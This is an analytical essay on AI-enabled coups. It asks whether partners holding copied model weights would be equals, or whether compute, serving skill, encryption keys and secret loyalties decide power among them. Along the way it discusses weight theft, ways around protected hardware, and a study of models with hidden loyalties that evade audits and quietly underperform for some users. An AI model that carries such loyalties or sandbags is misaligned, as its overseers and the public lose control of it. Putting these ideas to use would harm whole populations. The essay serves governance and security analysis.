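# Copied model weights and scarce computing power: what partners in an AI-enabled seizure of power would fight over

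## Partners who share an AI system, and what each could take

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a very small group seizes power over a country by using advanced AI to do what earlier plotters needed many human supporters to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. They think the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try it. The seizure may be sudden and armed, or slow, as when an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time.

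Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups without AI between 1950 and 2010, enough to study how coups work. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson borrows an account from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On this account, a military coup depends mostly on who soldiers expect to win. Soldiers do not want to fight others from their own country, so each wants to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince all of them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they capture the radio station. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot safely find out what their colleagues think. But the plotters still have to govern afterwards, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced so much discontent across society that it handed power back.

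Even autocracies depend on human participation at every level, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their own institutions. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall or interpret a rule more leniently than intended.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this constraint. If robots replace soldiers and software replaces civil servants, a leader could have a workforce loyal to that leader alone, meaning it would put the leader's instructions ahead of the law and anyone else's orders. They do not expect this by default, since developers will face pressure to make AI systems follow the law, but they worry that someone with enough authority will override that pressure, especially in a crisis. They estimate that a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI systems come to need no more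 computation than a human brain, with each copy working about five times a person's hours. All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed when they wrote, and much of it also assumes that armies and governments have already installed it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that publishes research and career advice, Hadshar added that nobody can seize another person's labor. A ruler can lock a worker up, but that doesn't give the ruler the worker's labor. AI labor, however, comes from machines, which can change hands.

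### Why the partners might turn on each other

A small group that seizes power has to stay united, a problem a single leader doesn't have. In an old-fashioned junta, the general brings the troops and the interior minister brings the police, so each needs the other. If AI systems can do the work of both the troops and the police, each partner becomes replaceable. Forethought's researchers also conclude that after a coup, a leader could replace every human supporter, including the closest allies, with loyal AI. Those allies can foresee this, so each has a reason to remove the others before they act, and each knows that the others have the same reason. A sceptic about small-group takeovers can conclude that the group will break up soon after it wins, or will never form, because people who expect the partnership to end this way have little reason to start it.

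*The Oligarch Control Problem*, a short set of notes on the few people who may come to own very powerful AI, contains a version of this argument. These owners might keep each other in check, but they may also reasonably fear attack from one another even when there is plenty for everyone, especially if the next advance would give one of them a brief lead. That fear creates a risk of first strikes. The notes include no model or historical cases, so they show little more than that the worry is coherent. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the Forethought research posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that an alliance with someone who seemed to be on your side breaks easily, so it is wiser to join with everybody else to prevent the coup.

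How often such fear would lead to betrayal depends on what a partner gains by moving first, which in turn depends on what the partner would have to seize. Singh's plotters target the radio station and the ministries. In a regime that runs on AI, the target might be a file, a password, a building or a power line, and different people might control them.

### Weights, chips and data centers

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets these numbers, adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. It takes a long time and a great deal of specialized hardware. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, likens training to designing and prototyping a new aircraft. Once training ends, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and the copy works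 exactly as well as the original.

Inference means running a trained model to get work out of it. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on data-center management, defines it as using a trained model to make predictions or classifications on new data. A language model writes a report or a computer program by predicting one small piece of text after another, so inference covers everything the model does for its user, including writing a battle plan for a coup leader.

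Inference needs chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), four to eight GPUs typically go into a server, servers go into racks, and fast connections join many racks into a pod, the largest unit in which every chip can exchange data with every other at nearly the same speed. A data center houses all this along with the cooling and the power supply. One that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. Computing hardware accounts for only 35 to 40 percent of the construction cost and cooling for another 15 to 20, so someone who stole every chip would still lack most of what the money had bought. The chips would also be hard to move. *Cognitive Infrastructure* gives the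 power draw of a modern AI rack as 30 to 50 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could supply between 20,000 and 33,000 racks, or fewer after allowing for cooling.

"Compute" is the usual word for this processing capacity, meaning the chips and the memory, buildings and power they need. People use "copy" to mean two things. One is a second file of the weights. The other is a running copy, which is one stream of work by a model loaded on chips. A single set of weights can support a great many running copies. Hadshar meant running copies when she told 80,000 Hours that AI workers can multiply at the flick of a button, and she added that this takes money and compute and could run into compute shortages.

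### Possession, control and denial

When people talk about who "has" an AI system, they mix up three things. Possession means holding the system, physically or as a file. Control means being able to use it for one's own ends. Denial means being able to stop someone else from using it. "Custody" can serve as the general word for all three.

Possession, control and the ability to deny use to others can belong to different people. Suppose a safe containing money stands in Anna's cellar and only Ben knows the combination. Anna possesses the safe and the money, but she can't spend it. Ben can open the safe only if Anna lets him into the cellar. Each can therefore deny the money to the other, and neither controls it alone. In a rented flat, the tenant has both possession and control, since she lives there and uses the rooms as she likes. The landlord has neither, but he can change the locks while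 she is out. The electricity company also has neither, but it can make the flat very hard to live in by cutting off the power.

AI systems can be divided in the same ways. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a government that loads its own AI onto its military robots. Its opponents may possess perfectly good AI of their own, but they can't put it on those robots because the government controls the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes separating possession and control on purpose. A state would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of compute that only that citizen could activate or lease out, but the citizen would never possess a chip. The hope is that the key would give people the kind of leverage workers now have from being able to withhold their labor.

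Taking control of a machine is usually harder than denying it to someone else. Bombing a data center denies it to everyone, including the attacker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army can disable it or give the attacker control of it. A partner considering betrayal would have to capture the machines intact if they needed them for the next stage of the plan, but could cut a cable if they only needed the others to be helpless for a day.

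### Three partners with the same weights

In an invented case, three people have just seized a country together. One heads the AI company that trained the model, another owns the data centers where it runs, and the third is the security chief, who commands the police, the guards and any armed machines the new regime has. Two of them fit Forethought's list of likely plotters. The data-center owner is not on it, and whether that is an oversight is part of the dispute. The three partners do not fully trust one another, so each has taken home a drive with a copy of the model's weights.

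On one view, which can go by the name of the equal-copies view, the precaution works:

1. Anyone who has the weights can copy them quickly and at almost no cost, so every partner can have the same model.
2. Whoever has a copy of the model has its capability.
3. The three partners are therefore equals.
4. Equals can punish one another for a betrayal, so each deters the others, much as nuclear-armed rivals may.

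The compute view leads somewhere else:

1. Weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips, and the amount of work they do depends on the amount of compute.
2. Compute is scarce. Nobody can copy a data center, and whoever controls one can keep the others out.
3. Partners with identical weights can therefore differ enormously in what they are able to do.
4. The contest between them moves from the model to the compute, and to whoever controls it.

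Both views accept that model weights are easy to copy, but they disagree about whether having the weights amounts to having the capability. On that point, the compute view starts with the better support. *Extreme power concentration*, a research overview on LessWrong, says in a footnote that freely downloadable weights spread access to the model, but running AI at scale still depends on a handful of chip designers, chip makers and cloud companies. In an appendix, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count it as a danger if many people have access to a model but the inference compute needed to get the best out of it is highly concentrated. Both passages are only a sentence or so long, and neither is about partners inside a ruling group.

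*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), following earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, lists the properties that make compute useful for governing AI: it is easy to detect and measure, few firms supply it, and its holder can exclude others. The same properties would help a data-center owner control two partners. But the paper aims to weaken this kind of control by splitting training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware. The scarcity in the compute view therefore depends on how people now build and run AI, and it could weaken.

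The equal-copies view can still be right even though compute matters. If a betrayer needs only a few running copies to do everything they want, a modest room of servers may be enough for each partner, and the owner's thousands of racks add little. The compute view also leaves open whether betrayal becomes more likely. The owner's strong position might tempt them to betray the others, or the other two might decide to move against the owner first.

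Both views also assume that a copy obeys whoever runs it, and both are weaker if it does not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The researchers built models of three sizes with a hidden loyalty to a particular person or group, then tried to detect it using only methods available to an auditor who can question the model from outside. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to, but stayed low overall. Inspecting the training data worked much better.

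In the three-partner case, only the company head is sure to have the training data. The owner and the security chief could compare digital fingerprints and find that all three partners' files match. The model could still perform at full capability for one partner and quietly underperform for the other two, which Forethought's researchers think a secretly loyal system could do. The partners would then have unequal capability despite having identical copies, and controlling the data center would not give a partner control of the work done there.

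The model might also serve none of the partners. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that an authoritarian state cannot count on AI agents, because they have none of the feelings that make people loyal or afraid of punishment. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* made a more practical argument, that coup leaders would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over to them. The commenter added that the leaders could not easily use people to keep the AI in check, because most people would be against the coup.

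## What a copied set of weights gives its holder

Economists sort goods by two properties, and weights and chips differ on both. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good rival if one person's use of it rules out another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A loaf of bread is both. A parking space at a shopping center is rival, because two cars can't stand in it, but hardly excludable in practice, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. The design for a new machine is non-rival, because any number of factories can use it at once. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, while excludability also depends on law and technology. In Romer's example, an owner can make computer code excludable through encryption or a legal ban on copying.

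Model weights, like code, are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them does not limit anyone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts trained models among the non-rival goods that people can easily share, and contrasts them with chips, which an owner can physically keep from others. A holder can exclude others from using weights only while keeping them secret or locked, and nobody can recall a readable copy once it is out.

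The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* the same day that seven providers were already selling access to it on one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Each provider could run the model without stopping the others from doing so. Moonshot kept some legal control by requiring hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. That requirement depends on courts to enforce it, and people who have just seized a country are unlikely to worry about them.

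Romer writes production as F(A, X), where A stands for the non-rival inputs and X for the rival ones. A firm with a finished design for a disk drive can double its output by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without a second design. In symbols, F(A, λX) = λF(A, X) for any multiple λ. If A is the weights and X is the chips, electricity and operators, this is the compute view from the three-partner case, in which output is proportional to machines. A second copy of the weights adds nothing for someone who already has one, and matters only because it lets another person start producing. Romer acknowledges that the formula doesn't account for factories coming in whole units. AI servers also come in whole units, and a large model doesn't run at all below a certain number of chips.

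### How long a copy takes

The file's size is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the storage each one needs. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in a little over 13 minutes, and the file fits on a portable drive.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, lists a four-bit storage format for the weights, so at half a byte each they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, presumably because some parts of the model need more precision. Copying the file over the same line would take about 21 minutes. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but even one ten times as large would take only about three and a half hours.

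Whoever runs the building can make copying much slower. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, would physically limit how fast data can leave the rooms where the weights are. At one megabit a second, for example, Kimi K3's file would take 144 days to transfer. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, and the draft would allow bigger transfers only on encrypted physical media. A partner who can plug in a drive could therefore still copy the weights in minutes, but one who has to send them through a restricted connection would need far longer.

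### What the file leaves out

A partner who gets a readable file home still has to make the model work. The easiest missing piece to replace is probably the agent framework, the program through which a model runs commands and edits files. Moonshot AI recommends its own framework, but its published results suggest the choice barely matters. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's framework and 67.3 with another, and on an in-house test it did slightly better with Anthropic's than with Moonshot's.

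A model that is supposed to direct the police also needs police records, camera feeds and a way to send orders. In the three-partner case, the security chief controls these, and the other two partners can't get them by copying the weights.

Serving software loads the weights, spreads them over many chips and handles requests. Free programs do this well for models of a familiar design. Kimi K3's design was new, and most of the assumptions built into the free program SGLang did not hold for it, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). SGLang's developers had the model working on release day, with help from Moonshot and the chip company Nvidia. Their first version generated 44 tokens (small pieces of text) a second for a single request. A partner working alone might not get much further in months, but the SGLang team reached about 113 by reworking the code,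 and about 423 by adding a small model that guesses the next few tokens for the large one to check. Two people with the same weights and chips could therefore differ almost tenfold in speed when handling one request at a time. The guessing helps less on a busy server.

The SGLang team also reported that an early version of one component used a slightly wrong formula. Every output looked right, but the model's internal state drifted from its correct values. A partner working without the model's developers might run a damaged copy and never find out.

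Skilled operators are hard to copy because, as Romer points out, a skill belongs to one person, while a design can be used in many places at once. Training a second person takes as much work as training the first. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes getting the model to run on older Nvidia chips. vLLM failed because of a memory bug, but another serving program worked. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) rates the job as "hard", even though it lists the same chip type as verified. AI may be making skilled operators easier to replace. Moonshot advertises that Kimi K3 can do low-level chip programming, so a partner already running any capable model could use that model to help install a better one.

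The user needed 16 chips in two servers, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip. That installation is small enough that a determined security chief could probably find a room for it. Sixteen is also close to the minimum number of these chips, since each has 141 gigabytes of memory and some of that is needed for the computation itself. Someone with fewer than the minimum could not run even one copy of the model. Northflank (2026), a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serious use.

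The training data and methods are the hardest to replace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, examines how a company could protect them. A company can guard its weights in one place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The study concludes that this makes the know-how far harder to contain. It also means that a departing engineer takes some of it without trying, but nobody can copy all of it onto a drive.

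Discussions of theft come to similar conclusions. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee argues that a thief can learn from stolen weights how a model is built, but little about how its developer trained it. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could learn more by asking the model about them, though a reader of the post doubted that this would yield much. Banerjee also thinks a thief, even one backed by a state, couldn't make money by selling access to the model, because the original company has more chips and lower costs.

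Sella Nevo, who directs a security research center at RAND, seems to think that what the file lacks matters less. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says the weights save a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and calls the missing architecture details and expertise "fairly small potatoes" by comparison. He also treats the cost of running the model as negligible, at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

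Nevo worries about a thief who wants to do one terrible thing, for which a few thousand dollars of computing might be plenty. Banerjee's thief is a seller who has to serve a whole market every day. A partner in a ruling group might be in either position, closer to Nevo's thief when planning the arrest of two colleagues and closer to Banerjee's when replacing a civil service.

### Why a copy ages

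A copied set of weights doesn't wear out, but it loses value as other people's models improve. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how fast this happens, because they include both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 93.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1. On SWE-Marathon, which tests long software projects, they scored 14 and 39. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer model ran at a higher effort setting and Moonshot has its own model to promote. Still, someone who had copied GPT-5.5 would have been only slightly behind the newer model on the science questions but far behind on the software projects. They would also have been behind Kimi K3, which is free to download and scored 42 on SWE-Marathon.

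Banerjee thinks a stolen model's value depends mostly on how it compares with open models. If the open models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen one adds little. An unreleased model that makes its owner's AI research five times faster would be worth much more, because the thief could use it to catch up. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model's value is limited because the next generation will soon surpass it. Nevo said it depends on the purpose. In a long economic contest between countries, the model's age matters, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would have been. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the company has built a better one.

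The same distinction applies among partners. An old copy can still read intercepted mail or draft decrees as well as it ever did. It does worse when used against another partner's newer model, for example to find flaws in a computer system that the newer model is repairing. The company head has the staff to build the next version but needs the data-center owner's machines to train it. The data-center owner and the security chief could insist on receiving every new version as it comes out. Without such an agreement, the copy in the security chief's safe falls behind as soon as the first new version is finished. If the group stops training altogether, the three copies stay equal to one another and fall behind only models developed abroad.

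### Encrypted weights and protected chips

So far the drives have held readable weights, but a company that takes security seriously wouldn't leave them in that form. The case for protecting them is several years old. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described weights as an AI company's crown jewels, which a thief could abuse almost without restraint. A summary with the same title, published by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. The RAND report also defined five security levels, the highest of which, Security Level 5, should plausibly defeat the best efforts of the most capable states.

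Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. It protects weights well on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the machine might then read them out. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware.

In outline, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity key that nobody can read out. When the machine starts, the chip uses this key to sign a statement of what it is and which code it is running. Whoever controls the weights checks the statement and, if it is in order, sends the decryption key to that chip alone. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read, does the work, and encrypts the results before they leave. As *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points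 out, a company can then run its model on someone else's machines without handing over a readable copy. The data-center owner in the three-partner case could therefore have the encrypted weights on disk and copy them, but would not get a usable model.

The company head would normally hold the decryption key. Gekker and colleagues say that the hardware vendor manages keys in these systems by default, so all three partners would also depend on a chip company outside the group, and quite possibly outside the country.

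As of 2026 the protection is only partly in place. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to models in everyday service, and the main cloud companies already sell the basic technology. But Gekker and colleagues say a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems, and that managing keys at large scale is one of the obstacles. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and so has a reason to stress what is missing, though RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for that kind of bias. Thiergart and colleagues also found specific gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers do not promise to resist physical attacks. People with physical access to a machine have defeated protected hardware before. The protection is therefore weakest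 against the data-center owner, who has the best physical access and is the partner it most needs to stop.

Stronger designs exist mostly on paper. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants leading companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort with the same goal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that would meet that level, with fixed software, few connections and one-way data links. RAND's researchers think it could be built now with proven technology, but they recommend detailed design and prototyping, so one would probably not be operating during a coup in 2026. Gekker and colleagues describe a sealed module that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. They expect it to take several more years.

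### Splitting the key

If one person holds the key, the other two have swapped dependence on a file for dependence on that person. They could split the key instead. Suppose any two of the three should be able to unlock the model, but no one alone. Mark the key as a number on the vertical axis of a graph, draw a line through it at a random slope, and give each partner a different point on the line. Two points fix a line, so any two partners can work out where it crosses the axis. A single point fits a line through every possible key, so one partner alone learns nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which makes the secrecy exact.)

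The number of partners needed to unlock the model affects how power is divided among them. If any two of the three can unlock it, they can also shut out the third, which is what each partner fears most. If all three must agree, each has a veto, and if one dies or flees with the only record of a share, no one can unlock the model. Companies already consider similar controls for more ordinary reasons. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and Sastry and colleagues discuss joint control over risky training runs.

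Partners who split a key also have to reassemble it somewhere to use it. If they do this on the data-center owner's computer, the owner may be able to keep the whole key, which would end the split after its first use. They could instead reassemble it only inside protected hardware, but then they would be exposed to that hardware's weaknesses. Or they could avoid reassembling it. *OML* (Cheng, 2025), a set of slides on distributing models without giving up control of them, proposes cutting a model in two. Users would get most of it, while a small but essential part would stay with the owner, or several parties would run that part jointly so that none of them could take it over.

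That is a research proposal. Cheng mentions a form of encryption that lets a computer work on weights without decrypting them, but it needs about a thousand times as much computation. Cheng also argues that perfect protection is impossible, because someone who holds the locked model and can ask it unlimited authorized questions will eventually have enough answers to reconstruct what it does. Gekker and colleagues likewise warn that a user of their sealed module could train a new model on the old one's answers. A partner with plenty of chips and time could do this without the key.

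### Who really has a usable copy

With the protection common in 2026, the company head is the partner most likely to have readable weights. Gekker and colleagues note that confidential computing has concentrated on running models and has done less to protect them during training, so the company's own staff probably had the weights in readable form before anyone protected them. The company head also has the people who know how to run and improve the model, but has nowhere to run it at scale.

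The data-center owner has the machines and people who know how to maintain them. If the company uploaded readable weights, the owner can also copy the model overnight. With encrypted weights, the owner must defeat the hardware's security protections to get a usable copy of that model.

The security chief may have the least usable copy of the three. Matching digital fingerprints would not reveal this, because encrypted files match just as well as readable ones. The only convincing test is to run the copy on machines that neither of the others controls. A security chief whose copy fails that test could download Kimi K3 or a similar model and run it on two seized servers without anyone's permission. Locking the group's own model therefore protects only its lead over the best free model, and in July 2026 that lead was small on many of the tests Moonshot published.

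The key becomes the thing worth seizing when nobody has kept a readable copy, the chips won't run the model without the key, and no free model is good enough for what the partners want to do. But a typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a card. Like the weights, it can be copied, so a partner who steals one gains access without taking it from anyone else. Only one person can hold a key sealed inside a single device, but such a device is a poor target for a raid. Thiergart and colleagues want such hardware to be able to erase its secrets when someone tampers with it, and a clumsy raid could then leave all three partners with identical files that none of them can open.

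## Where the comparison with shared nuclear weapons holds and fails

The equal-copies view borrows its last step, that equals deter one another, from the theory of nuclear deterrence. Deterring people means frightening them out of doing something by threatening to punish them for it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes this from defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, as a fortress does. A nuclear missile can't block an attack, but it can punish the attacker. A copy of the weights on a drive in a partner's safe doesn't protect the partner either, so if it keeps the other two honest, it must be because of what the partner could do to them afterwards.

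### Why a few warheads can be enough

Before nuclear weapons, a state with a larger army could usually demand more and expect to win a war. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) summarizes the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that nuclear weapons removed this advantage. They fit so much explosive power into a small package that a small force is as effective as a large one, provided each side can still strike back after an attack. Waltz suggests that Libya would not try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. A hundred surviving bombs would hardly deter it more than two. For the same reason, he thought it made no difference that the United States had ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union six thousand.

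The balance between two nuclear-armed sides is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Bombers hit on the runway can't retaliate. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, questioned the belief, common in the 1950s, that two sides with nuclear weapons were automatically safe from each other. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares the unstable case to a gunfight in the Old West. People called the revolver an equalizer because it let either man kill the other, but it didn't ensure that both would die, so shooting first was an advantage.

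Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, adds that both sides must stand to lose more than a victory could be worth. It made sense for Britain and France to fight the Second World War because, although they came out worse off than they went in, they would have been worse off still if they had let the Nazis win. He doesn't think anyone could say that after an all-out nuclear war. The damage could also come within hours or days, which leaves little time to negotiate. John Mueller thought that modern conventional war was frightening enough to keep the peace without nuclear weapons. Jervis replied that at least one side in a conventional war can hope to gain, and that either side can stop when its losses grow too large. But he agreed that these political effects don't depend on the physics of the explosion. Another weapon that produced them would serve as well, and in principle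 an AI model could be one.

A weapon equalizes its holders, on this account, under four conditions:

1. A few of them do more harm than an attacker could accept.
2. Some would survive a first strike.
3. The holder can use them without anyone's help, before the attacker can prevent it.
4. The attacker knows this, or at least strongly suspects it.

Waltz requires that a nuclear force be able to survive without having to fire early on what may be a false alarm. He also requires that no one be able to set it off by accident or without authority.

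### Schelling's distrustful partners

Schelling's best-known example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling says that partners who suspect one another of planning to run off with their joint assets face the same problem. His model therefore fits the three-partner case with little adjustment.

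Take two of the partners. Each gets 1 if both stay loyal and 0 if both attack. A partner who attacks a loyal one gets *h*, and the victim gets −*h*. Each also has some probability *P* of attacking even when it makes no sense, through a mistake, irrationality or a secret preference for betrayal. A partner who stays loyal can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and one who attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Loyalty is the better choice as long as

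*P* < 1 − *h*.

Suppose *h* is 0.5. If the other partner has a 20 percent chance of attacking, loyalty is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4. At 60 percent, loyalty is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2. Below the threshold the partners live with the risk, and above it both attack at once, because each can see that the other has to. Schelling had wanted to see whether fear would grow as each person's worry added a little to the other's, but that doesn't happen in this version.

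If *h* is greater than 1, betrayal is the better choice even against someone who is certain to be loyal. Schelling then supposes that a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q* and otherwise gains nothing, which changes the condition to *P* < 1 − *Qh*. With *h* at 1.5 and *Q* at 0.4, the partnership survives as long as each thinks the other less than 40 percent likely to attack for no good reason. So partners can gain by visibly making their own surprise attacks less likely to work. In Schelling's example, two people keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them.

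Giving partners copies of the weights helps in this model only if it lowers what a betrayer can expect to gain, as it would if the victim could still ruin the winner afterwards. If the winner ends up with the computers and the victim has only a copy of the weights on a drive, *h* is about the same as before.

### Sagan's reply

Waltz was more optimistic about nuclear weapons than most people. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate, describes his world as one of safety nets beneath safety nets, in which Iraq would behave more cautiously with the bomb than without it. Scott Sagan gave the main reply in a later book he co-wrote with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan accepts that states have every reason to keep their weapons safe and hidden, but he doubts that their armed forces will manage it, because large organizations follow routines,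 protect their budgets and learn mainly from disasters.

His evidence includes some embarrassing cases. US Navy leaders did not want the missile submarines that became the safest part of the American arsenal. The Soviet navy ran a secret communications cable along the seabed and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there, which helped an American crew find the cable and tap it. In 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel and believed they would deter an attack. Its patrols went up at dawn, when it expected any attack to come, and landed at 7:30 for fuel and breakfast. The Israelis attacked at 7:45 and destroyed most of the force.

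Some newer critics doubt a different part of the theory, arguing that nuclear-armed states still compete much as states always have. Avey (2023) reviews four of their books in *Just Like Yesterday?* and replies that parts of their own arguments, especially about wars that escalate by accident, imply that such states still have reasons to hold back. If the critics are right, the three partners would scheme against one another, though perhaps more carefully, even if a copy of the weights were as good as a warhead.

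### Putting a hidden copy to the test

Copied weights are more likely than warheads to survive an attack. Waltz imagines a small nuclear state that hides ten real weapons and ten dummies. The security chief could make twenty real copies in a day and leave them with relatives, and a betrayer who found nineteen would still leave the chief with a complete copy. In 1962, American air commanders promised that they could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. Nobody could sensibly promise to destroy any percentage of the copied weights, because they wouldn't know how many copies existed.

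But the security chief couldn't use the copied weights to punish anyone without chips, electricity, somebody who can run the model, and enough freedom to give the order. The two servers that can run Kimi K3 draw roughly 20 kilowatts at full load, which is a lot for a farmhouse. Sagan's cases suggest that habits would reveal the hiding place sooner than a search would. To keep the copy current, somebody would have to take each new version there, and a driver who makes the same trip after every release is easy to follow.

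A copy is slow to use because the partner must first find chips. A slow punishment deters as well as a fast one if the betrayer can't use the delay to prevent it, and Waltz prefers forces that don't have to hurry. A missile submarine can wait for weeks before it fires, but its crew already have everything they need on board. A partner who has a drive but no chips still has to get some, and meanwhile the betrayer can use the whole data center to help look for the partner.

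The comparison is weakest on harm. A warhead destroys the same city whether its owner has one or ten thousand. The harm a model can do depends, for most purposes, on how many copies are running and how long they work. It also depends on what they are up against. Waltz quotes Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, who observed that newer weapons don't make older ones useless if the two never have to fight each other. That is true of missiles, but battleships did have to fight each other, so Britain's launch of the *Dreadnought* in 1906 made every older battleship out of date. Rival models also have to fight each other, so a two-year-old copy on two servers, matched against the newest version on thousands of racks, is like an older battleship facing the *Dreadnought*.

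Showing the other partners what a copy can do also weakens it as a threat. A country can test one bomb and keep the rest, but if the security chief proves that the model can break into the data center's control system, the owner will repair the flaw and the attack will no longer work. The chief could instead leave the others guessing, as Israel did with Egypt, which in Waltz's account could not tell whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty. Waltz thinks a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter because the retaliation would be so terrible, but having email read by a former colleague is not terrible enough for a small chance of it to deter the owner.

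### One catastrophic act

The comparison works best for a partner who needs to do only one thing. Suppose the security chief has two servers that the others don't know about and readable weights for a model that could plan an attack to black out the country for months, or guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus. This partner, who resembles Nevo's thief, might need only a few running copies for either. The data-center owner's 20,000 racks would then matter no more than having ten thousand warheads instead of six thousand.

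Even these threats differ from nuclear weapons. Making the virus requires a laboratory and materials as well as a model, and causing the blackout requires access to the grid's computers. The other partners can also use their running copies for defence, by finding the grid's security flaws first or speeding up work on a vaccine. No comparable effort will stop a warhead that has already reached a city. A partner with far more compute may therefore be able to reduce the harm to a bearable level, which would restore the inequality that the threat was supposed to remove.

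Waltz raises a different objection in discussing struggles for power inside a nuclear state. He can't see why any faction would use the bomb, or on whom. The three partners probably live in the same city and want to rule the same country. A blackout or an epidemic would hit all three and damage that country, so the threat is hard to believe while its maker still has something to lose. It becomes easier to believe once the others have sent soldiers to the maker's house. Waltz says that nobody wants to make a nuclear state feel desperate, and he accepts that one side in a civil war might fire a warhead at the other's stronghold. Such a threat might keep the partners from killing one another, but not from quietly removing a colleague from his job.

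Even without chips, a partner with readable weights could also threaten to publish them if betrayed. The partner could leave drives with several friends and ask them to post the file if they stop hearing from the partner. To prevent publication, the betrayer would have to find every friend in time. Publication would give the group's model to foreign governments and to its opponents at home, many of whom have their own chips.

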